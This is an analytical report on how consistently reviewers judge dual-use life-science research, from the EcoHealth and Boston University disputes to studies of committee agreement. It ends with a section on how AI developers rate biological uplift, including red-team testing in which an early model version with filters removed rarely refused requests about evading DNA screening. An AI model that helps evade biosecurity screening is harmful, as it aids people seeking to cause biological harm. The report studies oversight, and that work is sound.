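The condition used a threshold of one log, which means a tenfold increase in growth. A number should be easier to apply than a phrase such as "reasonably anticipated," but NIAID changed the comparison and the required response between versions, as the HHS memorandum shows:

| Document | Growth that activated the condition | What EcoHealth had to do |
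|---|---|---|
| Letter of July 2016 and award notice of November 2016 | More than one log above the parental backbone strain | Stop all experiments with the viruses and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| Award notice of May 2017 | None, because NIAID left out the condition by mistake | Nothing stated in the notice |
| Award notice of June 2018 | More than one log compared with wild-type strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further research might need HHS review |

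The parental backbone strain is the virus that scientists used to build the chimera, while wild-type strains are those found in nature. Comparing the chimera with one may give a different result from comparing it with the other, and the plural "strains" doesn't make clear which comparison to use. The 2018 version also dropped the requirement to stop.

EcoHealth's final progress report, for the grant's fifth year, was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. It described an experiment in which mice infected with a chimeric virus became sicker than mice infected with one of its natural parents. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that this result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away, as the grant required. The HHS memorandum is more cautious about the threshold, recording NIH's finding that the experiment had "possibly" exceeded one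 log (a tenfold increase).

EcoHealth disputed the measurement in its response to the audit, which the HHS Office of Inspector General printed in full. It said that virus growth normally means the concentration of infectious virus. The experiment had measured copies of the viral genome, which can also come from dead or incomplete particles. EcoHealth added that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment, that the experiment used few mice, and that nobody had repeated it. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect but weaker reasons for not reporting it, because an early warning is meant to let someone else examine an uncertain result.

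EcoHealth also said that it had already reported the experiment. It claimed that the fifth-year results came from the same experiment as results in its fourth-year report, that it had emailed that report to NIH in April 2018, and that NIH raised no concern when they spoke that July. If so, this is EcoHealth's strongest defense, because NIH would have had the evidence for years and done nothing.

According to HHS, NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that the experiments were different. The inspector general reported only that NIH could not determine whether they were the same. NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks in November 2021, and EcoHealth forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute but received no records. EcoHealth blamed political tensions and NIH's decision to cut off the institute's funding 18 months earlier.

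By EcoHealth's account, the experiment would have taken place in the fourth year, under the award notice that omitted the condition. But the July 2016 letter contained a stricter version of the condition, and HHS considers the condition to have applied through the fifth year. EcoHealth might therefore have had a duty to stop the experiments as well as report them.

Another dispute was over the word "immediately". EcoHealth argued that NIH had set no deadline and that its annual report was timely notice. The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed that a progress report could count as immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had defined how or when EcoHealth should notify it. NIH also waited almost two years to ask for the missing fifth-year report, although its procedures required it to follow up within 30 days. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, but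 auditors found no record that it had reported this to NIH.

NIH agreed to define "immediate notification" within 90 days of the audit's publication in January 2023. In July 2026, that was the only one of the audit's 15 recommendations that the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed as open.

The public argument became more confused because people defined "gain-of-function" differently. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NIH (2021) denied ever approving a grant for gain-of-function research that would have made coronaviruses more transmissible or lethal "for humans." The 2014 pause referred to mammals, which include mice, so NIH's denial could be true even if an experiment produced an effect that the pause was meant to prevent. Scientists interviewed by PolitiFact were split on whether the experiment was high-risk gain-of-function research that needed further federal review.

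The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too genetically distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. Ebright (2024) told the Senate that a large preponderance of evidence indicates the pandemic began with a research-related incident, but the classification of these experiments would be open to dispute even if he were wrong.

### The Boston University coronavirus study

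In October 2022 a newspaper claimed that researchers at Boston University had created a deadly new COVID strain. They had made a chimera of the Omicron variant and the original virus and described it in a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. They worked at biosafety level 3, according to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*.

Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* called the newspaper's claims false and said the research had made the virus less dangerous. The university's biosafety committee, which includes scientists and local residents, had approved the work, and so had the Boston Public Health Commission.

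Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that NIAID had not known the work involved a chimeric virus. The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research* quotes an NIH statement that NIAID had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments. NIH was examining whether its grants policy or the P3CO framework applied to them. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

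The university replied that it had no duty to report the work because NIAID had not funded it. The team's director conceded that the guidelines were not completely clear and called the subject "a murky world." In a letter to NIH, Boston University (2022) reviewed the federal awards connected with the paper. One had helped support shared laboratory materials, some of which the researchers later used, and two others had paid for shared instruments. The university argued that the study was outside the scope of the infrastructure award, even though the paper acknowledged that award.

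The university's reading is plausible, since almost any experiment at a large university uses something the federal government once paid for. If that were enough to require P3CO review, the rule would cover much more than the proposals it was written for. But under the university's reading, a laboratory could develop its skills and equipment with federal support, then avoid review by paying for the most worrying experiment from another source.

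The biosafety committee decided whether the work could go ahead in that laboratory, while NIH asked whether it should have had a say, so the two didn't really disagree about the danger. Reviewers may not have had to judge the potential for misuse, because SARS-CoV-2 was not among the 15 agents in the 2014 DURC policy and the P3CO framework covered only research that an HHS agency was considering funding.

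The university's claim about danger depends on which virus the chimera is compared with. A chimera can be less harmful than the original virus and more harmful than Omicron, so one scientist could call it a loss of function and another a gain. A reviewer deciding whether an experiment "enhances" a virus must first choose which parent virus to compare the result with. The 2018 version of EcoHealth's reporting condition also left that choice unclear.

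CBS News reports that FDA researchers had helped to make chimeras of Omicron and an ancestral strain and tested them in mice, which is partly comparable to Boston University's work. The FDA's internal committees approved the study, and the agency said it did not count as P3CO research. This supports Boston University's position, because reviewers elsewhere had seen no need for P3CO review of similar work.

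But the FDA said its study aimed to find ways to weaken the virus for use in vaccines. Its reviewers may have relied on the P3CO framework's exclusion for vaccine work, in which case their answer wouldn't apply to a study with another purpose. The FDA was also judging research by its own staff. Boston University's strongest defense is still that it followed the procedures that clearly applied and had approval from a public health authority outside the university. NIH could reply that a funder can't oversee risky work if it first learns of that work from the news.

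### NIH's grant search in 2025

After the executive order of May 2025, NIH and its grantees searched existing grants for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The search led to the 40 suspensions that Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported, about half of which were of tuberculosis projects.

The final total of 40 leaves out how many projects NIH staff first flagged, how many NIH leaders added or removed, and why. Those details matter because staff and leaders applied the same definition to the same grants at almost the same time. If leaders added a project after learning something new about it, their decision would be consistent with the staff's, but if they had the same information, the two groups would have disagreed about what the definition means.

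The tuberculosis projects can be compared with an earlier decision, because the 2024 policy had excluded the bacterium from Category 1. The rule changed over the following year without any change in the bacterium.

NIH can defend the suspensions by noting that the order covers research that makes a pathogen resistant to treatment, and that a suspension is easier to reverse than an accident. Scientists can reply that the order also requires significant consequences for society, which a slow-spreading, treatable disease is unlikely to cause. They can add that treating drug resistance requires understanding it, and that a suspension can ruin an experiment that takes months.

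Grantees' searches probably added to the variation. A tuberculosis researcher using the University of Michigan's form, which followed the 2024 categories, might reasonably have concluded that a project was out of scope, while a university working directly from the executive order could have reported the same project.

At least one senior official accepted that such disagreements were unavoidable. U.S. Right to Know quotes Jeffery Taubenberger, then acting director of NIAID, as saying on a podcast with the NIH director in August 2025 that "very reasonable, very well-informed people could fall on opposite sides of the line," wherever officials drew it. His remarks frustrated some biosecurity advocates because they had hoped for an end to federal funding of this research.

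He is probably right about borderline cases, but a rule that names its exclusions, as the 2024 policy did, leaves fewer of them.

### Which disputes involved real inconsistency

The table separates the individual disagreements, because some of the disputes contain more than one.

| Disagreement | Were the facts the same? | Was the rule the same? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB in December 2011 and March 2012 | No; new data and revised papers | Mostly | The same board |
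| The 12 and the six on Fouchier's paper | Yes | Yes | Members of one board |
| NIH and EcoHealth on the growth threshold | Disputed; original records missing | Same text, but key terms undefined | Funder and grantee |
| Boston University's committee and NIH | Largely | No; safety for one, jurisdiction for the other | University and funder |
| Tuberculosis in 2024 and 2025 | Largely | No | Different officials |

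The vote on Fouchier's paper is the only clear case of reviewers giving different answers on the same evidence under the same rule. NSABB, by contrast, reversed its decision after receiving better data, which made it look less consistent but more trustworthy than if it had refused to reconsider.

The EcoHealth dispute is harder to classify. NIAID appeared consistent because it gave the same answer in 2016 and 2018, although the rule had changed. But its reasons differed, and the same officials reviewing their own decision could easily repeat an earlier mistake. Missing notebooks may make it impossible to settle whether the experiment crossed the reporting threshold, and better judgment by reviewers wouldn't fix that. NIH could have avoided some of the argument by specifying the measurement, the comparison strain and the deadline before the experiment began.

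These cases are well known because people disagreed about them, so they can't show how often reviewers disagree in general. The NSABB votes do show how much the rate of disagreement can vary between two similar cases. The 18 voting members form 153 pairs. On Fouchier's paper, 72 of those pairs, or 47 percent, voted on opposite sides, even after two days of discussing the evidence together. The vote on Kawaoka's paper, which concerned the same virus and the same kind of result, was unanimous.

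## How far trained reviewers agree when they judge the same project

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) compared judgments of the same projects by 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students of synthetic biology, the field that redesigns organisms to do new things. Each participant worked alone, using a form adapted from NIH's 2014 companion guide, so the results show how much people differ before a committee discusses the project.

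### Four projects from a student competition

The projects came from the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, in which teams of mostly undergraduates spend a summer on a synthetic biology project. iGEM keeps detailed records of past projects and has a large staff of volunteer safety reviewers, so it could supply the cases, the novices and many of the experts.

Greene and colleagues first ran a pilot survey with a separate group of experts. They wanted projects worrying enough to deserve a review, but different enough from one another that reviewers would probably rate them differently. They chose these four:

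| Project | What the team wanted to do | Why a reviewer might worry |
|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Protect crops from bacterial infections | Someone might adapt the delivery method to spread something harmful |
| Non-canonical amino acids | Widen the range of proteins that biologists can design | Someone might design new toxins or evade the screening of DNA orders |
| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | Someone might use the methods to make other pathogens more dangerous |
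| Psilocybin | Produce a psychedelic drug cheaply for mental health research | Cheap production of an illegal drug might lead to theft, crime and harm to users |

None of the four involved a listed agent, so neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a university committee to review them. But research outside the lists could still be DURC.

Between July and November 2021, participants read a packet of four to eight pages on each project they reviewed, condensed from its student team's safety form. The packet left out iGEM's own assessment of the risk. Participants then answered questions about possible harms and benefits, went through the government's definition of DURC, and rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They then considered eight ways of managing the risk, from extra training to stopping the project. Participants could review as many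 of the four projects as they liked, and experts reviewed two on average. Each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers and 27 to 30 student reviewers.

Participants' ratings had to combine the potential harm of misuse with its likelihood, which the official definition does not require. Some of the variation may therefore come from different guesses about how many people want to misuse biology.

### How widely the ratings varied

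On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. From one experienced reviewer's rating of either project, an investigator could predict very little about the next reviewer's. The disagreement also made the projects harder to tell apart. Three of the four had statistically indistinguishable average ratings, even though Greene and colleagues had picked the set for its variety.

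The experts differed even more about the field as a whole. Their estimates of the percentage of current synthetic biology research that has the potential to be DURC ranged from 3 to 100 percent. The average was similar for both groups, at 46 percent for the experts and 48 percent for the students, but the experts' answers were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points compared with 23 for the students.

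Part of this gap may come from different readings of the word "potential". An expert who answers 100 percent may mean that almost any finding could contribute to harm in some way, while one who answers 3 percent may be thinking of results that someone could use more or less as they stand. But the participants had the official definition in front of them when they answered, so if they did read the word that differently, the definition did little to produce a shared reading.

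Greene and colleagues had expected the experts' project ratings to vary less than the students', because experts might draw on a common body of knowledge. They found no evidence that the experts' ratings varied less, either across all four projects or on any one of them. With so few experts, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result still counts against the assumption that experience will lead reviewers to agree.

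The experts had more relevant knowledge. Sixteen of the 18 had at least a master's degree, compared with 10 of the 49 students, and the experts rated their familiarity with the concept of DURC at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.28 for the students. They also gave lower risk ratings, averaging 2.32 compared with 2.93 for the students. So expertise seems to have lowered the ratings without bringing them closer together.

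Most of the difference between the groups came from the psilocybin project, which the experts rated at 1.80 and the students at 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different ideas about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, a sentence in the instructions clarifying the scope could have prevented the disagreement.

Enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain the variation, since participants' risk ratings had no significant correlation with how exciting, familiar or beneficial they found the project. This is mildly reassuring about reviewers but not about investigators, because no participant stood to gain from the work they judged.

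The guide's questions had no visible effect either. The students rated each project right after reading about it and again after working through the questions, and their average rating barely changed. Greene and colleagues had thought the questions might make the students notice how uncertain they were. However, their test compared averages, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The experts rated each project only once, after the questions, so the experiment can't show whether the guide helps the people most likely to use it.

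### The near miss that experts rated lowest

These results don't show who was right, but the experts may have been too lenient on the immune escape project. They gave it their lowest average rating, 1.60, and none endorsed stopping it, whereas iGEM regards it as a near miss. The student team had built in a safeguard to limit the fungus's spread outside the laboratory but had not addressed dual use, and in 2019 iGEM introduced new policies on gain-of-function projects.

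The experts agreed that the project could go ahead. If iGEM is right that it deserved more scrutiny than it got, this is a small example of experts agreeing on a judgment that was too relaxed.

The experts can reasonably defend their ratings, though. "Near miss" may describe a failure of process, since a team had made a pathogen better at evading immunity without anyone considering misuse. That could alarm the organizers even if the fungus, which infects cockroaches, posed little danger to people, and the experts were rating only the danger. The label is also a judgment, made by people who knew how the project had turned out and what they had failed to ask about it.

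This is weak evidence against the experts, because it rests on one project and the average for psilocybin was only 0.2 points higher. But it is the only outside verdict in the experiment that can be compared with the ratings, and the experts' ratings conflict with it.

### Agreement about what to do

Committees also have to decide what to do about a risk, and reviewers who disagree about its size might still choose the same precautions. Greene and colleagues gave reviewers eight options: more training, closer monitoring, better biosafety, better biosecurity, a study of countermeasures, a plan for communicating the results, a change to the experiment, and stopping the project. They counted a reviewer as endorsing a measure if the reviewer thought the team should "seriously consider" it or should not continue without it.

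Two randomly chosen experts who had reviewed the same project agreed on about 60 percent of the eight measures. They agreed 81 percent of the time on whether to change or stop the project, mostly because few experts endorsed either. They agreed only 53 percent of the time on the six milder measures. Agreement also varied by project, from 50 percent on insect vectors to 70 percent on psilocybin.

Sixty percent sounds like moderate agreement, but people who know nothing about each other's reasons will also agree fairly often. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or 30.4 percent. Suppose that each reviewer endorses each measure independently with that probability. Two reviewers then agree whenever both endorse a measure or both decline to:

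0.304² + 0.696² ≈ 0.092 + 0.485 ≈ 0.58

The experts would agree about 58 percent of the time by chance, and they did only slightly better. Their Cohen's kappa would be about 0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

This comparison is a rough estimate that Greene and colleagues did not make. It assumes for simplicity that all eight measures are equally popular on every project, when in fact far fewer reviewers want to stop a project than want a communications plan. Dropping the assumption would only raise the estimate, because reviewers who rarely endorse a drastic measure will usually agree to reject it whatever the project is.

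If, for example, experts endorsed each of the two drastic measures 11 percent of the time and each of the other six 37 percent of the time, they would endorse almost the same number of measures overall. Independent reviewers with those rates would agree about 80 percent of the time on the drastic measures and 53 percent on the others, very close to the experts' actual rates of agreement. The survey responses are public as *Greene et al. 2025 data* (2025), so anyone could calculate the exact figure.

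Despite the low agreement, the experts' answers made sense as a set. Those who rated a project as riskier also tended to endorse more measures, with a correlation of 0.49. The experts also responded to the details of a project. They recommended better biosecurity for the psilocybin project more than 80 percent of the time, presumably to prevent theft of the drug. Agreement could be close to chance even if every expert had careful reasons for each answer, as long as those reasons differed between experts.

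### What a panel of five would miss

A university committee needs only five members, so some opinions that are fairly common among experts will be missing from it by luck. Two of the eight experts who considered stopping the insect vectors project endorsed doing so, and one of eight endorsed stopping the psilocybin project. Greene and colleagues calculated how often five reviewers picked at random from a population with the same opinions would include nobody who held that view. The column for panels of ten extends their calculation:

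| Share of experts who endorse stopping | None on a panel of five | None on a panel of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 (insect vectors) | 0.75⁵ = 23.7% | 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% |
| 1 of 8 (psilocybin) | 0.875⁵ = 51.3% | 0.875¹⁰ = 26.3% |

Doubling the panel makes it much more likely that someone will raise the objection, but not necessarily that the objection will prevail. Suppose that a quarter of experts would stop a project and that panels decide by majority vote. A five-member panel would stop the project about 10 percent of the time, while a ten-member panel, which needs at least six votes, would stop it only 2 percent of the time. Two separate panels of five would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same project in about 19 percent of cases, compared with about 4 percent for two panels of ten.

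Larger panels are more consistent partly because they outvote minorities more reliably. This helps when the quarter who would stop the project are mistaken, but if they have noticed a danger that the others missed, larger panels will wrongly approve it nearly every time unless the minority can persuade someone.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only eight experts. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for two out of eight runs from about 3 to 65 percent, so the chance that a panel of five would contain nobody who wanted to stop the project could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 85 percent. "Endorsed" is also used broadly here, because it includes an expert who thought only that the team should seriously consider stopping.

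Universities fill these committees with colleagues, who are likely to think more alike than experts picked at random would, so a committee is more likely to lack a dissenter. Greene and colleagues add that a group whose members already agree tends to become more certain as it talks. They note that this fits anecdotal reports of committees approving nearly every project. Those reports fit equally well with NIH's expectation that nearly every project would be manageable.

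### How much of this would carry over to real committees

Greene and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much reviewers' judgments vary in practice, mainly because of the choice of cases. iGEM's rules exclude work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the pilot survey removed projects that raised little concern, so most of the remaining projects were borderline. Reviewers would presumably agree far more often about clear cases, such as work with smallpox or bread mold. The 60 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of agreement across life sciences research.

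But agreement on difficult cases matters more, because obvious ones hardly need a committee. The four projects also look more typical now than they did in 2021, because the 2026 policy doesn't exclude them by limiting review to a list of agents.

Participants also couldn't ask the student teams any questions, and several wrote that they didn't have enough information. Reviewers may have filled gaps in the packet with different guesses, some optimistic and some pessimistic. In a real review, they might settle such points by calling the investigator. The missing information probably explains some of the variation, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

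The small sample makes it hard to compare groups. Greene and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more between experts and students on the five-point scale. The experts were also volunteers, all from the United States, Canada or Europe. Reducing the four possible answers about each precaution to two may have hidden some disagreement, since an expert who thought a precaution was worth considering and one who thought it essential were counted as agreeing.

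Greene and colleagues conclude from the variation that different institutions probably tolerate different levels of risk, and that these can't all match what the public would accept. The results support the claim that reviewers are inconsistent better than they support this explanation. Two reviewers with the same tolerance for risk could rate a project 2 and 5 because one expects the experiment to fail and the other expects it to work. Separating tolerance from prediction would require asking reviewers what they think will happen and how bad an outcome would have to be before they would stop the project.

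A remaining objection is that committees discuss projects and these reviewers did not. Groups tend to make better judgments than individuals, and Greene and colleagues expect them to vary less. But discussion doesn't always produce agreement. The biosecurity advisory board, for example, split 12 to 6 on the Fouchier paper. A proper test would give one project to many committees. Researchers have run that kind of test in a neighboring field, where committees review research on people.

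### Ethics boards that reviewed the same study

In England, the Health Research Authority coordinates 67 research ethics committees, and a study at several hospitals normally goes to only one of them. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) arranged with the authority to send the same application to 12 committees. The proposed trial would compare continuing milk feeds with pausing them while premature babies receive blood transfusions. Both practices are common. The committees had agreed to take part in a comparison at some point, but their members didn't know that this application was being used for it.

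Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected that babies would be enrolled unless their parents opted out. One rejected this outright as "recruitment without consent." Another accepted that an opt-out design could be justified in some studies, but not in this one.

Unlike the participants in the dual-use experiment, these committees could question the researchers, and this resolved some objections. One committee first said that the opt-out process did not seem ethical and should change, but approved it after seeing more evidence. Ten committees objected to a passage telling parents that babies might benefit from being in the trial. All of them accepted a milder wording except the committee that rejected the application without corresponding with the researchers. The dispute over consent remained because it was about a principle on which the researchers refused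 to compromise.

The authority also runs exercises in which committees review a real application that they know has already been reviewed. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed the minutes of two such exercises. Of the fifteen committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, nine gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes or more information, and six gave an unfavorable one. Of the twenty that considered a study of sleeping boxes for newborns, fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavorable one.

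One way to compare these splits is to ask how often two reviewers, or two committees, taken at random from those that judged a case would disagree:

| Case | Who judged it | Split | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the insect vectors project | 8 individual experts | 6 to 2 | 43% |
| Publishing the Fouchier paper | 18 members of one board, after discussion | 12 to 6 | 47% |
| Premature babies trial | 12 committees | 9 to 3 | 41% |
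| Herbal medicine trial | 15 committees | 9 to 6 | 51% |
| Sleeping box study | 20 committees | 15 to 5 | 39% |

An even split would put these figures at only a little over 50 percent, so all five are high. The cases were unusually contentious, so the figures don't estimate how often committees disagree in general. Gale and colleagues built their application around features such as opt-out consent to test whether committees would accept them, although they had expected them to. The splits in the authority's own exercises may also overstate the final disagreement, since those committees couldn't speak to the researchers and some might have changed their opinions if they could have.

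The committees disagreed about which issues deserved attention as well as about the verdict. They raised 130 distinct themes about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe calculated a consistency score, the share of a committee's themes that most of the other committees also raised. It averaged 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleeping boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies trial.

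A committee can score low for a good reason, because it loses points when it spots a serious problem nobody else has noticed. It is more troubling that Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why similar discussions of the herbal medicine trial had led to different opinions. Many real committees may be like the two imaginary ones that agreed on every fact about the plague project but disagreed on whether it was DURC.

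Reviewers also disagree about less contentious studies, though often about the conditions to impose. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes how 14 American review boards handled the same study on improving health care. Twelve used a faster procedure meant for lower-risk research, and two took the study to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required researchers to document participants' consent. The dual-use experts similarly agreed much more often about whether a project should go ahead than about which precautions it needed.

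The most discouraging result comes from reviews of animal research. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, randomly sampled 50 American animal research committees, collected three recently reviewed proposals from each, and had another committee review each proposal. The 150 proposals came from the committees' normal work, so nobody had selected them for being controversial. The two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated, and when one committee had turned a proposal down, the other usually approved it.

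Two committees can agree often even when their decisions are unrelated, if both approve most proposals. If each approves 90 percent at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), almost always because both said yes. University committees that clear nearly all the dual-use research they see would also agree often, but that would show very little about whether they could pick out the same dangerous project.

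Reviewers therefore disagree outside dual-use research too. If anything, the ethics committees had the easier job. They typically meet every month and consider about six studies at a time, and a national authority gives them templates, guidance and training. A university's dual-use committee may see only a few relevant projects a year and has no shared record of what other committees decided. Dual-use committees probably agree no more often than the ethics committees do.

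The causes of disagreement may differ, though. The three rejections of the premature babies trial were about whether a particular form of consent is valid, which the authority could settle for every committee by issuing a rule. A rule could also settle whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use concern. But reviewers would still have to judge whether an experiment will work and how much the result would help someone who wanted to misuse it.

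## How AI uplift determinations are made now

Like university review committees, AI developers have to judge how much something would help a wrongdoer. They have the advantage of judging a model that already exists, so an evaluation team can ask it questions and score the answers, whereas a committee has to predict what an experiment will yield. Someone then has to guess from the scores how much the model would help a person with a laboratory and bad intentions.

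### What a determination has to settle

Saying that a model "gives uplift" means little until someone specifies who receives the help, what harm they could do with and without it, and how large a difference matters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its flagship model in September, describes two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model is High if it can provide "meaningful assistance" to novices who want to create known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The thresholds come from the company's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice and uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

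Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a similar line between known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) and novel ones (CB-2).

| Element | DURC definition, 2012 and 2014 | OpenAI's High threshold | OpenAI's Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Not specified | A novice | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone |
| What harm | A significant threat with broad potential consequences | Known severe threats | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a full engineering cycle |
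| Compared with what | No comparison | Tools available in 2021 | Not specified |
| How much help | Enough that someone could "directly" misapply the result | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough to develop the threat |
| How likely the result is | "Reasonably anticipated" | No counterpart, because evaluators test an existing model | No counterpart |
| Place of benefits | Mostly after designation | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold |

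The DURC definition left each reviewer to decide which actor to consider. Naming the actor settles that question, but "basic relevant technical background" could describe a biology student or a professional brewer, who would need quite different help.

The fixed 2021 baseline prevents developers from arguing that a new model gives no uplift because it adds little to what rivals already offer. If models were compared with whatever is available today, that argument would mean that no model counted as giving uplift after the first dangerous release. But with a fixed baseline, a High rating doesn't measure how much difference a particular release makes, since a model could be rated High even if it were no better than a free competitor. DURC committees could take current availability into account, because under the federal guide widely available information was generally of lower concern.

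The definition is weakest on how much help counts as "meaningful". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that it isn't clear whether the model has to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. "Meaningful" therefore leaves about as much room for disagreement as "directly" did, and two evaluators with identical test results could reach opposite ratings.

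### From test scores to a rating

OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, including the tacit knowledge that experienced scientists rarely write down. It therefore uses four tests for the High threshold to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work.

One of the tests has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The 36 virologists who tried the questions averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78 percent. On another test, with 108 questions about errors in published procedures, Astra scored 41.36 percent, below the threshold of 54 percent, which was based on 19 scientists with doctorates. It exceeded the threshold on the other three tests, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company is considering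 retiring two of those three because models may now score too high on them to be distinguished from one another.

These thresholds compare the model with experts, but High is defined in terms of novices. A model that outscores most virologists can provide information a beginner lacks, but the beginner still has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand. None of the four tests includes a novice, so whether a model that answers well would help one is a matter of judgment. A review committee makes a similar judgment when it decides that someone could directly misapply a new result.

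The scores also depend on how evaluators treat refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous requests, which can make a capable model look less capable than it is. It therefore counts each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October. It has the same weights as Astra, with no additional training, but OpenAI changed how much the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of biological risk knowledge developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and Rosalind refused 9.4 percent. Astra's most frequent answers were right 63.3 percent of the time, and Rosalind's 78.3 percent.

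This is probably the 60-question test in the Astra report. If so, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and Rosalind 47, and both raw scores would fall below the 80 percent threshold of 48. Counting refusals as successes raises Rosalind's score to 51, or 85 percent, which is above the threshold. Astra must also have passed this test only after the adjustment.

The adjustment looks justified here, because the same weights gave more correct answers once the model refused less. But it also means the rating describes what the weights could do if the safety training failed, rather than how much help users get. Rosalind and Astra are both rated High, even though Rosalind's users get more help with risky questions.

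OpenAI handles the difference by restricting access. Organizations that want Rosalind must show that they have a legitimate life sciences mission, a credible use and control over who logs in. Qualified people must also review its output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions. A DURC committee worked in the same order. It first decided whether research was DURC and then decided which precautions would let it proceed.

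### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

Under the OpenAI framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI must not release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

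The advisers are less independent than a university committee, which had to exclude anyone with a direct financial interest in the project. Company leaders have such an interest in almost every model they review. The framework also has no equivalent of the funding agency, which could overrule a university's finding, or of the investigator's right to appeal. But a company that sells a model has more to lose from a public disaster than a university has from one obscure grant, so self-interest also gives the company a reason to be careful.

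OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team and divided responsibility for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other units, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an August report on a Russian technology site. This might put specialists closer to the models they assess, but it might also make ratings less consistent, because no single team now compares different types of risk. In the same month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

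Objections from outside testers sometimes lead developers to change a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers Astra's successor. SecureBio received access on 26 October and found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused all along.

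SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. That was enough time to repair a safeguard whose failure SecureBio had already reported, but it would have left very little time to reconsider the rating.

### Could an outsider predict the next decision?

OpenAI gave its first High ratings before it had strong evidence. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* then applied the same treatment to GPT-5's reasoning model. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, preserves OpenAI's explanation that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm but had chosen to be cautious.

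OpenAI later rated Astra, Rosalind and GPT-6.2 High as well. These ratings were easy to predict, because a more capable successor to a High model will almost certainly be High too. Predicting them requires no understanding of the tests. Similarly, if a committee has approved every previous project, people can predict that it will approve the next one without understanding its reasoning. If OpenAI ever lowered a rating, its reasons would be much more informative.

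Determinations at the Critical threshold are harder to predict. OpenAI used to run three tests for it. In the Astra report, it retired two of them and added three that it considered more relevant to real threats. None of the resulting four tests had a result above the threshold. OpenAI also reported the retired tests one last time, which helps readers compare old and new. Replacing tests is reasonable because they become less useful as models improve. But OpenAI chose the new tests, set their thresholds and judged its own model by them in the same document, and an outsider could have learned little from the old tests about how the new ones would turn out.

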